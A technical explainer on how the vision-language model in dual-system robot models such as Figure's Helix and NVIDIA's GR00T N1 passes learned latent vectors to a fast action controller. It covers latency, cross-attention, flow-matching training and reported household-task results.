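# Learned latent vectors between the reasoning model and the controller in dual-system robot models

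## Why robot models are split in two, and what passes between the parts

A dual-system robot model controls a robot with two neural networks. One is a large vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and has learned mostly from internet data. The other is a much smaller action model, which turns the robot's current state and the VLM's output into motor commands. Together they form a vision-language-action model (VLA), a general term for any model that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. In many of these designs, the VLM sends the action model a latent instead of a sentence or a set of coordinates. A latent is a list of numbers from inside the network whose meaning is learned in training, not assigned by a person.

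When a robot is told to "put the apple on the plate", the VLM can connect the word "apple" with a round patch in the camera image, even if the robot's own training data contained no apples. The action model has to move the hand to the apple and close the fingers at the right moment.

### The speed problem

Large networks are slow. Google's RT-2, an early VLA, used a VLM to output robot actions directly, as if they were words. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 55-billion-parameter version runs at 1 to 3 Hz (outputs per second) and the 5-billion-parameter version at about 5 Hz. A small conventional policy runs at around 50 Hz. Industrial robot controllers need inputs at 500 Hz or more, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026).

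Much of the VLM's work does not need repeating that often, because the apple's identity does not change and the plate mostly stays where it is. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene changes about once a second, while reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second.

How much delay hurts depends on whether anything in the scene moves. Most simulated benchmarks pause the simulated world while the model computes, so a slow model finishes later but fails no more often. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the targets move at 0.1 metres per second and added a controlled delay. A delay of 100 milliseconds, during which the target travels one centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to the robot acting on an old picture and stopping while it waits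 for the next answer. The old picture does more harm in precise placement, and the stops do more harm in tasks that need continuous motion.

One remedy is the action chunk, a short run of future actions that the model predicts in a single pass. Chunking raises the number of commands per second, but not the number of new images the model processes. The surgical model in *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) handles about 14 new inputs a second, yet its chunks could in theory supply a command every 3.5 milliseconds. The later commands in a chunk are still based on the old image, so if someone nudges the plate just after the camera captures it, the arm keeps moving toward where the plate was.

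Waiting between chunks costs time as well. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm executes 25 actions at 20 Hz and then pauses until the next chunk arrives. Its effective rate is roughly

S / (L + S·Δt),

where S is the number of actions in the chunk, L the round-trip delay and Δt the time per action. With a delay of 111 milliseconds the arm managed 17.7 actions a second, and with a delay of 3.65 seconds it managed 5.0.

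Better engineering has weakened the argument from speed. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut the time per pass of π0, a VLA with a VLM of about 3 billion parameters and an action model of 300 million, from over 100 milliseconds to 27.3 on one consumer graphics card with two camera views. In their test, it caught a falling pen every time. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) reports going from 15 to 55 Hz by generating actions in one step instead of ten. A model of π0's size on a good graphics card can therefore keep up with a camera. Speed is still a problem for larger VLMs and for robots with low-power chips, and Ma and colleagues suggest adding another VLM above theirs, running at 1 to 10 Hz, for scene perception and planning.

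Speed is only one reason to use two networks. Figure's announcement of *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, describes a trade-off in which VLMs are general but slow and motor policies are fast but narrow. Helix pairs a 7-billion-parameter VLM running at 7 to 9 Hz with an 80-million-parameter action model running at 200 Hz, and Figure says the separation lets its engineers improve each half independently. Training a VLM on robot data may also erase part of what it learned from the internet, which Cui and colleagues count among the main difficulties of single-network VLAs.

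A drawback of the split is that the slow network's message becomes outdated while the fast network acts on it. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A policy scored 97.5% when its VLM refreshed at the rate used in training, but only 61.4% when it refreshed every two seconds. Training on outdated messages, with the age of the message as an extra input, brought the score back to 95.5%. So most of the loss came from a mismatch between training and use, at least in a simulator where little moves except the robot.

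### From the picture of an apple to a list of numbers

A VLM first cuts its input into tokens, small pieces such as a word or a square of the image. It turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and every layer of the network then updates each embedding using the others. By the middle layers, the vector that started as the word "apple" may well contain information about where the apple is in the image. A chatbot uses the embeddings from its last layer to choose the next word. A dual-system robot model can feed embeddings from the last layer or an earlier one to the action model.

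Each of these vectors is a latent. The conditioning latent is the vector, or set of vectors, that the VLM passes to the action model to determine what that model should do. Helix passes one vector. *GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that passes a set of vectors, which the action model uses through cross-attention, an operation that gives one network a weighted mix of another network's token embeddings.

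### System 1 and System 2

Robotics papers usually call the VLM System 2 and the action model System 1. The names come from dual-process theories in psychology, in which System 1 is fast, automatic thought and System 2 is slow and deliberate. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) traces the names to Stanovich and West in 2000 and to Daniel Kahneman. Cui and colleagues credit *A Dual Process VLA* (2024) with bringing the theory into VLA research, but they find the structure already in *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), which introduced a design called Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB).

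The analogy with Kahneman's two systems is loose. In his account, System 1 handles most thinking on its own, and System 2 becomes active when intuition is not enough, starting from what System 1 supplies. In a robot, by contrast, System 2 runs continually at its own slow rate, and System 1 gets the task only from System 2's output.

System 2 often does no reasoning that a person could follow, such as "the mug is in the way, so move the mug first", although its name suggests that it does. In GR00T N1, the VLM processes the image and the instruction, and the action model receives the embeddings from the VLM's 12th layer. This is a middle layer, well before the point where a language model picks a word, so the VLM produces no sentence. Figure's System 2 produces a vector, although Figure writes that it can "think slow".

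Some designs also generate text, but the text is separate from the command that moves the arm. LCB's language model can write out what the robot is about to do, such as which block it will move and where, followed by a special action token whose embedding goes to the controller. Yang and colleagues train their VLM to write a short chain of reasoning after the prompt, but the features that reach the action model are bit-for-bit identical whether or not the VLM writes that text. Learning to write the reasoning does shape these features during training, and a separate check can use the text to stop a robot whose instruction does not fit the scene.

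Researchers also disagree about which models count as dual-system. Cui and colleagues require System 1 to have its own live camera input, so they exclude GR00T N1 and π0. NVIDIA calls GR00T N1 a dual-system model, and so does the survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which counts any VLM joined to an action expert through latent representations. Whether System 1 has its own camera input affects what the latent must convey. Helix's System 1 has a camera feed, so its conditioning latent may need to convey little more than "apple, onto plate". GR00T N1's action model gets its view of the scene through the VLM's embeddings, so they must include the apple's position.

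### What can cross the gap

A learned latent is only one kind of message the reasoning model can send to the controller. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) sort the intermediate outputs of VLAs into eight kinds. The table shows what the main ones would look like in the kitchen.

| Message | With the apple and the plate | Legible to a person? |
|---|---|---|
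| Words | "pick up the apple", later "place it on the plate" | Yes |
| Program code | a call to a grasping routine, with the apple as its target | Yes, for a programmer |
| Marks in space | a box around the apple, a point on the plate, a path between them | Yes, once drawn over the image |
| Goal picture | a generated image of the apple lying on the plate | Yes |
| Learned latent | one or more long lists of numbers | Not without further tools |

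Many movements are hard to put into words. *From LLMs to Actions* gives the example of step-by-step instructions for dancing to a song. A latent vector can vary continuously and has no fixed vocabulary, so it might encode a grip or a curve of the wrist that no short command could describe.

Shao and colleagues classify models as "hierarchical" if their intermediate outputs are readable and as dual-system if they are not. This definition leaves open how much a person could recover from the latent vectors with the right tools. *Libra-VLA* (2026) goes further and calls the latents in existing dual systems black boxes that make the flow of information opaque, though it is arguing for a rival design.

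The latent vector is opaque because of the way these models learn. System 2 computes a latent *z* from the image and the instruction, and System 1 computes an action *â* from *z* and the robot's current state. The right action, *a*, comes from a recording of a person steering the robot through the task by remote control. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the difference between *â* and *a*. Figure trains Helix this way, with a standard regression loss on the actions, and the error signal passes back from System 1 through the latent vector into System 2.

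Nothing in that procedure refers to *z* itself. No rule rewards the fortieth number for standing for "apple". In fact the individual numbers are arbitrary in a precise sense. Suppose System 1 starts by multiplying *z* by a matrix *W*. Take any invertible matrix *R*, let System 2 send *Rz*, and let System 1 use *WR*⁻¹ in place of *W*. Then

*WR*⁻¹ · *Rz* = *Wz*,

so the robot makes exactly the same movements and the loss is the same, although the numbers in the message have changed. Two training runs could end with equally capable robots whose latents look nothing alike, and a dictionary compiled for one would be useless for the other.

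The latent still has structure, because the VLM has already been trained on human text and pictures, and its embeddings reflect them. Cui and colleagues note that the VLM in *A Dual Process VLA* stays frozen. Robot training therefore only teaches System 1 to use existing embeddings. LCB ties its latent to language more directly. Besides the error in the actions, its loss includes a term that pulls the latent vector towards a frozen CLIP text encoder's embedding of a written description of the goal.

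### The conditioning latent is not the latent action

A second learned code with a similar name, the latent action, appears in the same papers. It represents the change between two video frames and usually serves as a training target. Researchers use it because videos of people handling objects are plentiful, while recordings that include motor commands are scarce.

GR00T N1 uses both codes. To obtain latent actions, NVIDIA trains an encoder to turn two frames from the same video into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. During this training, the code must match one of a limited set of learned vectors, so it has little room to copy the later frame and tends to record what changed, such as a hand moving left. The codes then serve as action labels for videos without motor data. NVIDIA shows that looking up similar codes finds similar arm movements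 across eight different bodies, robot and human. This result is evidence about the latent actions, not about the layer-12 embeddings that System 1 uses while the robot works.

The simplest way to tell a latent action from a conditioning latent is by whether computing it requires a later frame. An encoder needs that frame to extract a latent action, so it can only do so from a recording. System 2 has to compute the conditioning latent from the present image and the instruction.

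The latent action can also be the message between the two parts. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) trains a policy to predict the latent action from the current image alone, and a small decoder turns that prediction into motor commands with no other input. The approach helps when few demonstrations are labelled with motor commands. With labels for only 5 of 50 demonstrations per task and plain video for the rest, it raised success on a set of long simulated tasks to 54%, from 31% for a standard policy that could learn only from the 5 labelled demonstrations.

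The shared vocabulary causes confusion when a claim about one kind of latent representation is applied to another. Zhong and colleagues warn that "latent representations" keep people from stepping in to correct a failing policy, and may be unsuitable where strict safety guarantees apply. They use the term for codes learned through dedicated pretraining, including latent actions, so their warning does not directly cover Helix's vector or GR00T N1's embeddings. Their reasoning still applies to these, because they are no easier to read or correct by hand.

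### Three questions for the evidence

Researchers need evidence of what the conditioning latent carries. In the kitchen example, it might contain the apple's identity and position, the choice of hand, and the next step of the task, or only some of these. Researchers can look for this information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover it from the latent.

Finding a fact in the latent does not show that the controller uses it. A System 1 with its own camera may have learned from a few hundred similar demonstrations to put the round object on the flat one, and the latent may have little effect on what it does. The test is to change the latent and see whether the arm moves differently.

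A latent might encode the target and control the arm but still be unreadable to people. Someone standing beside the robot could not then use it to check, before the hand closes, that the robot is reaching for the tomato.

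## Helix: one vector sent to a 200 Hz controller

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, announced Helix in February 2025. The model controls a humanoid's upper body, including the wrists, individual fingers, torso and head. System 1 receives no text, so a natural-language command can affect the hands only through the single vector that System 2 sends.

### How a command becomes a vector

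Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of remotely controlled robots. To pair the recordings with commands, Figure showed short clips to a VLM and asked what instruction would have led to the movement. A clip of a hand lifting an apple onto a plate might get the label "put the apple on the plate".

System 2 is a VLM with open weights. It takes the camera image, the command and the robot's state, which consists of wrist poses and finger positions. Helix first converts these state measurements into vectors of the kind the VLM uses for its tokens. The VLM then processes all the inputs together and produces one continuous latent vector 7 to 9 times a second.

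Figure designed the vector to hold "all semantic task-relevant information" but reports no measurement of what it contains. It also does not explain how the VLM's many token embeddings become one vector. The vector could be the embedding of one special token, as in LCB, or the average of all the embeddings.

### How the controller uses the vector

System 1 is a small transformer with its own vision network, which Figure pretrained entirely in simulation. This network turns the current image into a sequence of feature vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. A learned projection *P* converts the latent *z* to the same format, and System 1 then works on the combined sequence

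[*Pz*, *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ].

The latent is therefore one more item in a list that otherwise describes the picture. The transformer weighs all the items when it computes a movement, and the weighting can change from moment to moment. If there are five objects on the table, only the latent specifies which one System 1 should reach for. Once the fingers are closing around that object, the picture may matter far more.

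The controller outputs targets for 35 degrees of freedom 200 times a second. They specify where the wrists should be, how far each finger should bend and spread, and which way the torso and head should face. Figure added one artificial output, an estimate of the percentage of the task that is complete. Helix uses it to predict when a behaviour should end, which makes it easier to run several behaviours in a row. A person can read this estimate directly, unlike *z*.

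One of Figure's demonstrations gives indirect evidence of what the vector contains. When someone told the robot to "pick up the desert item", it chose a toy cactus and grasped it with the closer hand. System 1 never received the word "desert", so the connection between the word and the cactus must have come from System 2. The vector must therefore have identified the cactus, whether by its kind, appearance or position, but the demonstration doesn't show which. It also doesn't show which network chose the hand, because both receive the image and the state of the robot's arms.

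Figure says that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects in systematic tests, but it gives no success rate.

### The hand-over through shared memory

Each robot carries two low-power graphics processors, one for each system. System 2 runs as a background process. It takes the latest image, robot state and command, computes a vector, and writes it to memory shared with System 1. System 1 runs as a separate real-time process and uses whatever vector is currently there. This hand-over is asynchronous, meaning that neither process waits for the other.

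The arrangement keeps the 200 Hz loop steady even if one pass of the VLM takes longer than usual. But if System 2 stopped updating the vector, System 1 could keep following the old one, and Figure describes no check that would prevent this.

Even in normal operation, the vector is always somewhat out of date. At 8 Hz, the middle of Figure's range, a new vector arrives every 125 milliseconds. System 1 issues a command every 5 milliseconds, so it uses each vector for 25 commands. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 6 centimetres between one vector and the next.

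System 2 takes time *D* to process an image, so the information in each vector is already *D* old when it reaches the controller. If a new vector arrives every *T*, the age of the information rises from *D* to *D* + *T*, then drops back to *D* when the next vector arrives. Figure does not publish *D*. If System 2 handles one image at a time and starts the next as soon as it finishes, *D* is about as long as *T*. The last column of the table is based on that assumption.

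| System 2 rate | Time between updates | Commands per vector | Hand travel between updates | Hand travel since the image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Hz | 143 ms | about 29 | 7.1 cm | 14.3 cm |
| 8 Hz | 125 ms | 25 | 6.3 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 9 Hz | 111 ms | about 22 | 5.6 cm | 11.1 cm |

A new command takes effect after a similar delay. If someone says "the tomato, not the apple" just after System 2 has started a pass, that pass finishes with the old command, and the next one takes another 125 milliseconds. The hand could keep moving towards the apple for a quarter of a second.

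The effect of the delay depends on what the vector encodes. A vector that identifies the target as an apple is still correct a quarter of a second later, but one that places the apple 20 centimetres to the left of the hand may by then be wrong by more than 10 centimetres.

### Training with a time offset

Figure prepares Helix for the delay by giving the two systems images from different moments during training. If δ is the offset, the calculation for time *t* is

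*z* = S2(image at *t* − δ, command)

*â* = S1(image at *t*, *z*),

with the robot's state left out for simplicity. Training compares *â* with the movement in the recording at time *t*.

Without the offset, System 2 would receive input from the same moment as System 1 in training. The vector could then carry the exact position of the hand, and System 1 could learn to rely on it. On the real robot, that position would be wrong by several centimetres. With the offset, relying on it already causes errors in training. Unlike some designs, Helix also passes the error signal back through the latent into System 2, so System 2 can learn to send information that stays correct for longer. The training method should change the vector in this way, but Figure has not shown that it does.

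Figure says it set the offset to match the difference in delay between the two systems on the robot. It does not say how long the offset is or whether it varies. A fixed offset could match the vector's age at only one point in the cycle, since that age keeps rising and falling.

In the simulated test by Yang and colleagues, such a match recovered nearly all the success lost to a two-second refresh. Helix updates about sixteen times as often, so it would probably lose less without the match. Figure has not published a comparison with and without the offset.

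### Why the controller has its own cameras

System 1 receives the same images as System 2 but processes them more often. If the apple starts to roll, System 1 can track it in new images while the vector still represents, in effect, the goal of picking it up. If System 1 relied on the vector to locate the apple, it would have to wait for the next update, which would give the apple's position from at least one VLM pass earlier.

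In Figure's example, two robots running the same Helix weights put away groceries. Each gets its own command, such as to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right or to receive the bag from the robot on its left. The receiving robot's hand has to follow the bag as the other robot moves it. System 1 makes those adjustments while the goal from System 2 stays the same.

Helix's controller can send 200 commands a second without receiving 200 new images a second. *Scaling Helix*, Figure's later account of Helix sorting packages, describes the policy's output as action chunks, which are sequences of actions predicted together. The cameras' frame rate also limits how often the controller gets a new image. For its next robot, Figure 03, Figure doubled the frame rate and cut the camera delay to a quarter.

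The package-sorting version also gives the policy inputs besides camera images. Figure added a short history of hand, torso and head positions, which maintains continuity between action chunks, and measurements of force. With these inputs, Helix can correct a movement partway through when a package slips or a grasp lands badly. The latent vector would be poorly suited to conveying a slip because it arrives only eight times a second.

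### Helix 02

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published about a year after the first announcement, describes a model that controls the whole body, including the legs. It adds a third network below the other two, with 10 million parameters and running at 1 kHz. This network, System 0, takes the positions and motion of the joints and body as input and sends motor commands that keep the robot balanced while it carries out the movement specified by System 1.

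Figure trained System 0 in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

In Helix 02, System 1 now sends System 0 target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. An engineer can read these targets because each number refers to a known joint. The command given to the robot is also readable, since it is in plain words, but the latent between System 2 and System 1 is not, because its numbers have no assigned meanings.

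Figure says that System 2 produces "a sequence of semantic latents", which System 1 turns into movement, but gives no test of whether the latents are semantic. "Sequence" could mean that System 2 sends a new latent for each step of the task, such as walking to the dishwasher and then opening it, or that it refreshes the latent continually, as in the first Helix.

The two readings differ a good deal in practice. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 separate actions, or about one every four seconds. If System 2 still runs at 8 Hz, which Figure does not state, it would produce around 30 vectors during each action. A researcher could fairly easily build a dictionary if each action had a single vector. If the vector changes with every image, the researcher would first have to find out what the 30 or so vectors for "open the dishwasher"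 have in common.

The robot also has to keep track of which dishes it has already put away. Figure says the robot maintains the state of the task over several minutes, but doesn't say whether System 2 or System 1 stores this information, or whether the robot looks at what is left in the rack instead.

Helix 02 also gives System 1 input from palm cameras, which show objects that the head cameras cannot see, and from fingertip sensors, which detect forces as small as three grams. One task is to take a single pill out of an organiser when the hand blocks the view from the head. Figure does not list the inputs to System 2. If System 2 has no palm camera, its latent could specify the pill as the target but could not specify where the pill is between the fingers.

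### Helix 2.5

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained it from random initialization on Index, the company's own dataset of human behaviour. Helix 02 had started from a pretrained VLM.

The first Helix's vector could encode concepts such as "apple" and "plate" that the VLM learned in pretraining. A model trained only on recordings of behaviour might organise its latents quite differently, depending on how much language the recordings include.

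It is unclear whether Helix 2.5 still has a conditioning latent. Two detailed news reports, Infobae's and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), mention neither a System 2 nor a latent vector.

Figure tested the model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the data for the tasks. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without any safety intervention by a person.

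Figure compared two policies with the same architecture and task data, one starting from random weights and the other from Index pretraining. 박정환 (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* on the Korean PyTorch forum.

| Task | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
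| Bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| All tasks | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower rate as 9%, although the counts come to 8.3%. The difference is small beside the gain from pretraining.

The comparison shows that Index pretraining helps, but not that it works better than starting from a pretrained VLM, because neither policy started from one. The closest evidence on that question is a comparison with an older Helix 02 policy, which Figure had trained with data from the place where it was tested. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5, tested in unfamiliar homes, matched the older policy's success rate with half the task data. That is impressive if it holds up, but the two policies differ in more than their starting point.

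The test also shows little about how Helix 2.5 handles commands, because Figure trained a separate version for each of the three tasks. A policy that only folds towels does not need a command to do so, whereas the first Helix used one set of weights for every task and needed the vector to identify the task.

Other roboticists quickly objected, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports two of their criticisms. Tony Zhao, co-founder of the competing company Sunday Robotics, said that the robot fails almost half the time and that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Sunday reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If each towel were an independent attempt, a 62% success rate for four would mean about 89% for one,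 which is closer to Sunday's 99% but still below it.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid systems, argued that the results prove that imitation learning does not generalize, since a system that generalizes should work in a new place every time. His standard combines generalization with reliability. A robot that failed 44% of the time in its own training home would be unreliable even if it generalized perfectly to new places. If Helix 2.5 does match a policy trained on site, much of the failure may come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes.

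The evidence still comes from Figure. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure does not claim to have solved general humanoid robotics.

### What Figure has not published about the latent

Figure's descriptions of Helix and Helix 02 leave out most of what an outside researcher would need to study the latent:

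- **The width of the vector.** Nobody outside the company can say whether it has a few dozen numbers or several thousand, and so how much it could carry.
- **The source of the vector in the VLM.** An embedding from a middle layer may keep more detail about the scene than one from the last layer, which the VLM has shaped for choosing words.
- **The delay and the offset.** The estimates of hand travel above depend on an assumption about System 2's processing time.
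- **Ablations**, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a model. Figure could freeze the vector partway through a task, swap in the vector from another task, or take away System 1's cameras, and report how often the robot still succeeds.
- **Any analysis of the vector's content.** Figure does not report whether similar commands produce similar vectors, or whether a probe could recover the name or position of the target.

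The ablations would be the most informative of these. If someone replaced the robot's vector with the one for "pick up the ketchup" and it still picked up the cactus, System 1 would be using something other than the vector to choose the object.

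## GR00T and related models: many embeddings read by attention

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots from March 2025, sends its action model a separate embedding for every piece of the image and instruction, whereas Helix's System 2 has to fit everything into one vector. GR00T's action model can therefore use the apple's embedding while the hand closes and the plate's while it opens. NVIDIA has published the weights of GR00T N1 and three later versions, so outside researchers can study these embeddings directly.

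### From the camera to the 12th layer

When someone tells GR00T N1 to "put the apple on the plate", the model scales the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, and a vision encoder turns it into 64 embeddings. If these form an even grid, each one starts from a square of 28 by 28 pixels. In an image that spans 1.2 metres of table, each square covers a width of 15 centimetres, enough for a whole apple. The hand needs a more exact position, so the embeddings have to encode where in the square the apple lies.

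The VLM is Eagle-2, which combines this encoder with the language model SmolLM2. SmolLM2 processes the image embeddings together with the instruction tokens, and GR00T N1 passes all the outputs of SmolLM2's 12th layer to the action model, one embedding per token. A second camera adds another 64 embeddings, and a longer instruction adds a few more.

The order of the tokens may affect which embeddings can reflect the instruction. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, the model card of a later version, describes placing the image embeddings before the instruction. Language models normally let each token use information only from the tokens before it. If GR00T's VLM follows this rule, its image embeddings cannot depend on the instruction, and the image square showing the apple gets the same embedding whether the robot should fetch the apple or the plate. Only the text embeddings could then combine the word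 "apple" with the picture, so the action model would need them to choose its target.

*GR00T N1* reports that embeddings from a middle layer gave faster inference and higher success than embeddings from the last layer. Inference is faster because the VLM can stop computing at layer 12. NVIDIA gives neither a reason for the higher success nor the success rates for each layer. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the choice of the next word, which the robot does not need, and lose some detail about the scene.

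N1.7, the newest of the four versions, also takes its embeddings from partway through the VLM. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a guide to running the model on a robot's own computer, the software deletes 12 of the VLM's 28 text layers before the model runs, so the VLM lacks the layers it would need to write a sentence. Yet NVIDIA (2026) describes the VLM's output as "high-level action tokens" and says it breaks tasks into steps. Any such steps would have to be encoded in the embeddings from layer 16, and NVIDIA reports no test for them there.

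### How the action model reads the embeddings

System 1 is a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into an action chunk over several passes. In GR00T N1, each chunk contains 16 actions, each with its own token. Another token represents the robot's state, such as its joint positions. Robots have different numbers of joints, so each type of robot has its own small network to convert states and actions to a common format.

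The transformer alternates self-attention and cross-attention blocks. In self-attention blocks, the action tokens and the state exchange information, which helps the 16 actions form one smooth movement. In cross-attention blocks, the action tokens and the state take in information from the VLM's embeddings.

Let *X* be a matrix with one row for each action or state token, and *H* a matrix with one row for each embedding from the VLM. Cross-attention multiplies them by three learned matrices,

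*Q* = *XW*_Q,  *K* = *HW*_K,  *V* = *HW*_V,

and then computes

CrossAttention(*X*, *H*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

Each row of *Q*, called a query, belongs to one action or state token. Each VLM embedding has a key, its row of *K*, and a value, its row of *V*. The product *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a similar range for any *d*. The softmax function then turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for the query's token is the weighted average of the values.

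Suppose the token for when the hand closes has a score of 3 with the apple's square, 1 with the plate's and 0 with a square of bare table. Softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The token therefore receives mostly information about the apple. A token for when the hand lowers the apple could give most of its weight to the plate, using the same embeddings.

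N1.7 uses a diffusion transformer variant that Jetson AI Lab lists as "AlternateVLDiT". The name and the model's settings suggest that its cross-attention blocks alternate, some using only text embeddings and others only image embeddings. This would keep the many image embeddings from crowding out the few from the instruction.

### From noise to a movement in four steps

GR00T N1 learns to produce movements through flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn noise into data along a straight path. Take a recorded action chunk *A* and a chunk *ε* of the same size, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A number *τ* between 0 and 1 sets how far along the path the training example lies:

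*A*^τ = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*.

At *τ* = 0 the chunk is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The action model *V*_θ receives this mixture, the VLM's embeddings *φ* and the robot's state *q*, and it has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. The loss is

*L*(*θ*) = E ‖*V*_θ(*φ*, *A*^τ, *q*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²,

where *θ* represents the trainable weights and E an average over recordings, noise and values of *τ*. *GR00T N1* prints the target as *ε* − *A*, which points the wrong way for the paper's own update rule and is probably a slip. Training picks noisier mixtures more often, with an average *τ* of about 0.4.

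On the robot, the model starts from fresh noise and repeats the update

*A*^(τ+1/K) = *A*^τ + (1/*K*) *V*_θ(*φ*, *A*^τ, *q*).

NVIDIA found that *K* = 4 steps worked well on every type of robot. For example, if one number in the chunk sets how far a finger should bend, and the right value is 0.8 but the noise starts it at −0.4, a perfect prediction at each step would be the difference, 1.2. Each step adds a quarter of that, 0.3, so the number goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8.

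A single step would be faster, but it works poorly when there are several good ways to move. Suppose half the demonstrators reached round the left side of a mug and half round the right. At the start, the noise gives the model very little information about which route to take, so its best prediction points to the average of the two. One full step would produce that average, which runs into the mug. Smaller steps let the model correct itself, because the noise is always a little closer to one route and later predictions push the chunk further that way.

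The VLM's embeddings stay the same during all four steps, but the action tokens change. Their queries change with them, so each step can weight the embeddings differently.

### One VLM pass for each chunk

*GR00T N1* gives a rate of 10 Hz for System 2 and 120 Hz for System 1 on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card. These figures suggest two separate loops, as in Helix. The timings that NVIDIA published with the code point to a simpler arrangement:

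| Part | Time on an L40 |
|---|---|
| VLM | 22.92 ms |
| Action model, four passes | 39.61 ms |
| Whole model | 62.53 ms |

The total covers exactly one VLM pass and four passes of the action model. In the released interface, a program likewise gives the policy one observation and gets back one chunk. So in the published software, the VLM seems to run once per chunk, and the action model does not keep running on an old message while waiting for a new one.

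The 120 Hz must therefore refer to individual actions. *GR00T N1* reports that a chunk of 16 actions takes 63.9 milliseconds to generate, which would allow up to 250 actions a second. Running the VLM ten times a second and using 12 actions from each chunk would give 120, but NVIDIA does not explain how it arrived at the figure. Its humanoid demonstrations use 20 actions a second, so a chunk lasts 0.8 seconds.

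If the apple starts to roll during those 0.8 seconds, GR00T N1 cannot react until the next VLM pass, because its action model, unlike Helix's, has no camera input of its own. This also means the action model never has to combine old embeddings with a newer image, so it doesn't need the time offset that Figure uses when training Helix.

Shorter chunks would let the robot react sooner. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T*, a training course for developers, teaches that chunks of 4 to 8 actions let the robot correct errors quickly but make its motion choppy, while chunks of 32 or more make the motion smooth but may cause the robot to overshoot. The course recommends starting with 16.

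The timings also show that GR00T's "fast" system, the action model, takes longer than its "slow" one, accounting for 63% of the time per chunk. The action model is also large. Of GR00T N1's 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion are in the VLM and nearly 0.9 billion are in the rest of the model, compared with 80 million in Helix's System 1. In N1.7, the diffusion transformer alone has 1.09 billion of the 3.14 billion parameters, according to Kasra99's *groot_dex_warehouse_ae*, a version adapted to warehouse work.

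The model can save some of this time by computing the cross-attention keys and values once and reusing them in all four steps, because they depend only on the VLM's embeddings. Jetson AI Lab did this for N1.7 on a Jetson AGX Thor, an onboard computer for robots, and also stored most of the model's numbers in 4 or 8 bits. These and other changes cut the time per chunk from about 126 to 40 milliseconds.

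The lower precision also applied to the VLM's layers, so it changed the embeddings the VLM sends to the controller. The average error against recorded movements rose from 0.0131 to 0.0158. Jetson AI Lab reports no measurable loss in task success but gives no success rates. If the result is right, the controller does not depend on the embeddings' exact values, and researchers interpreting them can probably ignore small differences.

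### Latent actions as targets

GR00T N1 uses latent actions as labels for videos of people and treats them as the actions of another type of robot. For a video of someone picking up an apple, the VLM processes the current frame and a description of the task, and the action model learns to turn noise into the latent action. The loss is the same as for real robot actions, with the latent action in place of *A*.

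The action model takes the conditioning latent as input and outputs the latent action. On a real robot, GR00T uses the output network for that robot's joints, not the one for latent actions. Training on latent actions could still change the conditioning latent indirectly, but in GR00T N1 only through the vision encoder, because NVIDIA kept the language model frozen.

NVIDIA also tried labeling videos with motor commands estimated by an inverse dynamics model, which learns from real robot recordings to infer the commands that led from one frame to another. The company tested both kinds of label on synthetic robot videos from a video generator. In simulated kitchen tasks, adding these videos raised the success rate by 4.2 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the number of real demonstrations. Latent actions did slightly better with 30 demonstrations per task, while the estimated commands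 did better with 100 and 300, probably because the inverse dynamics model needs robot data to become accurate.

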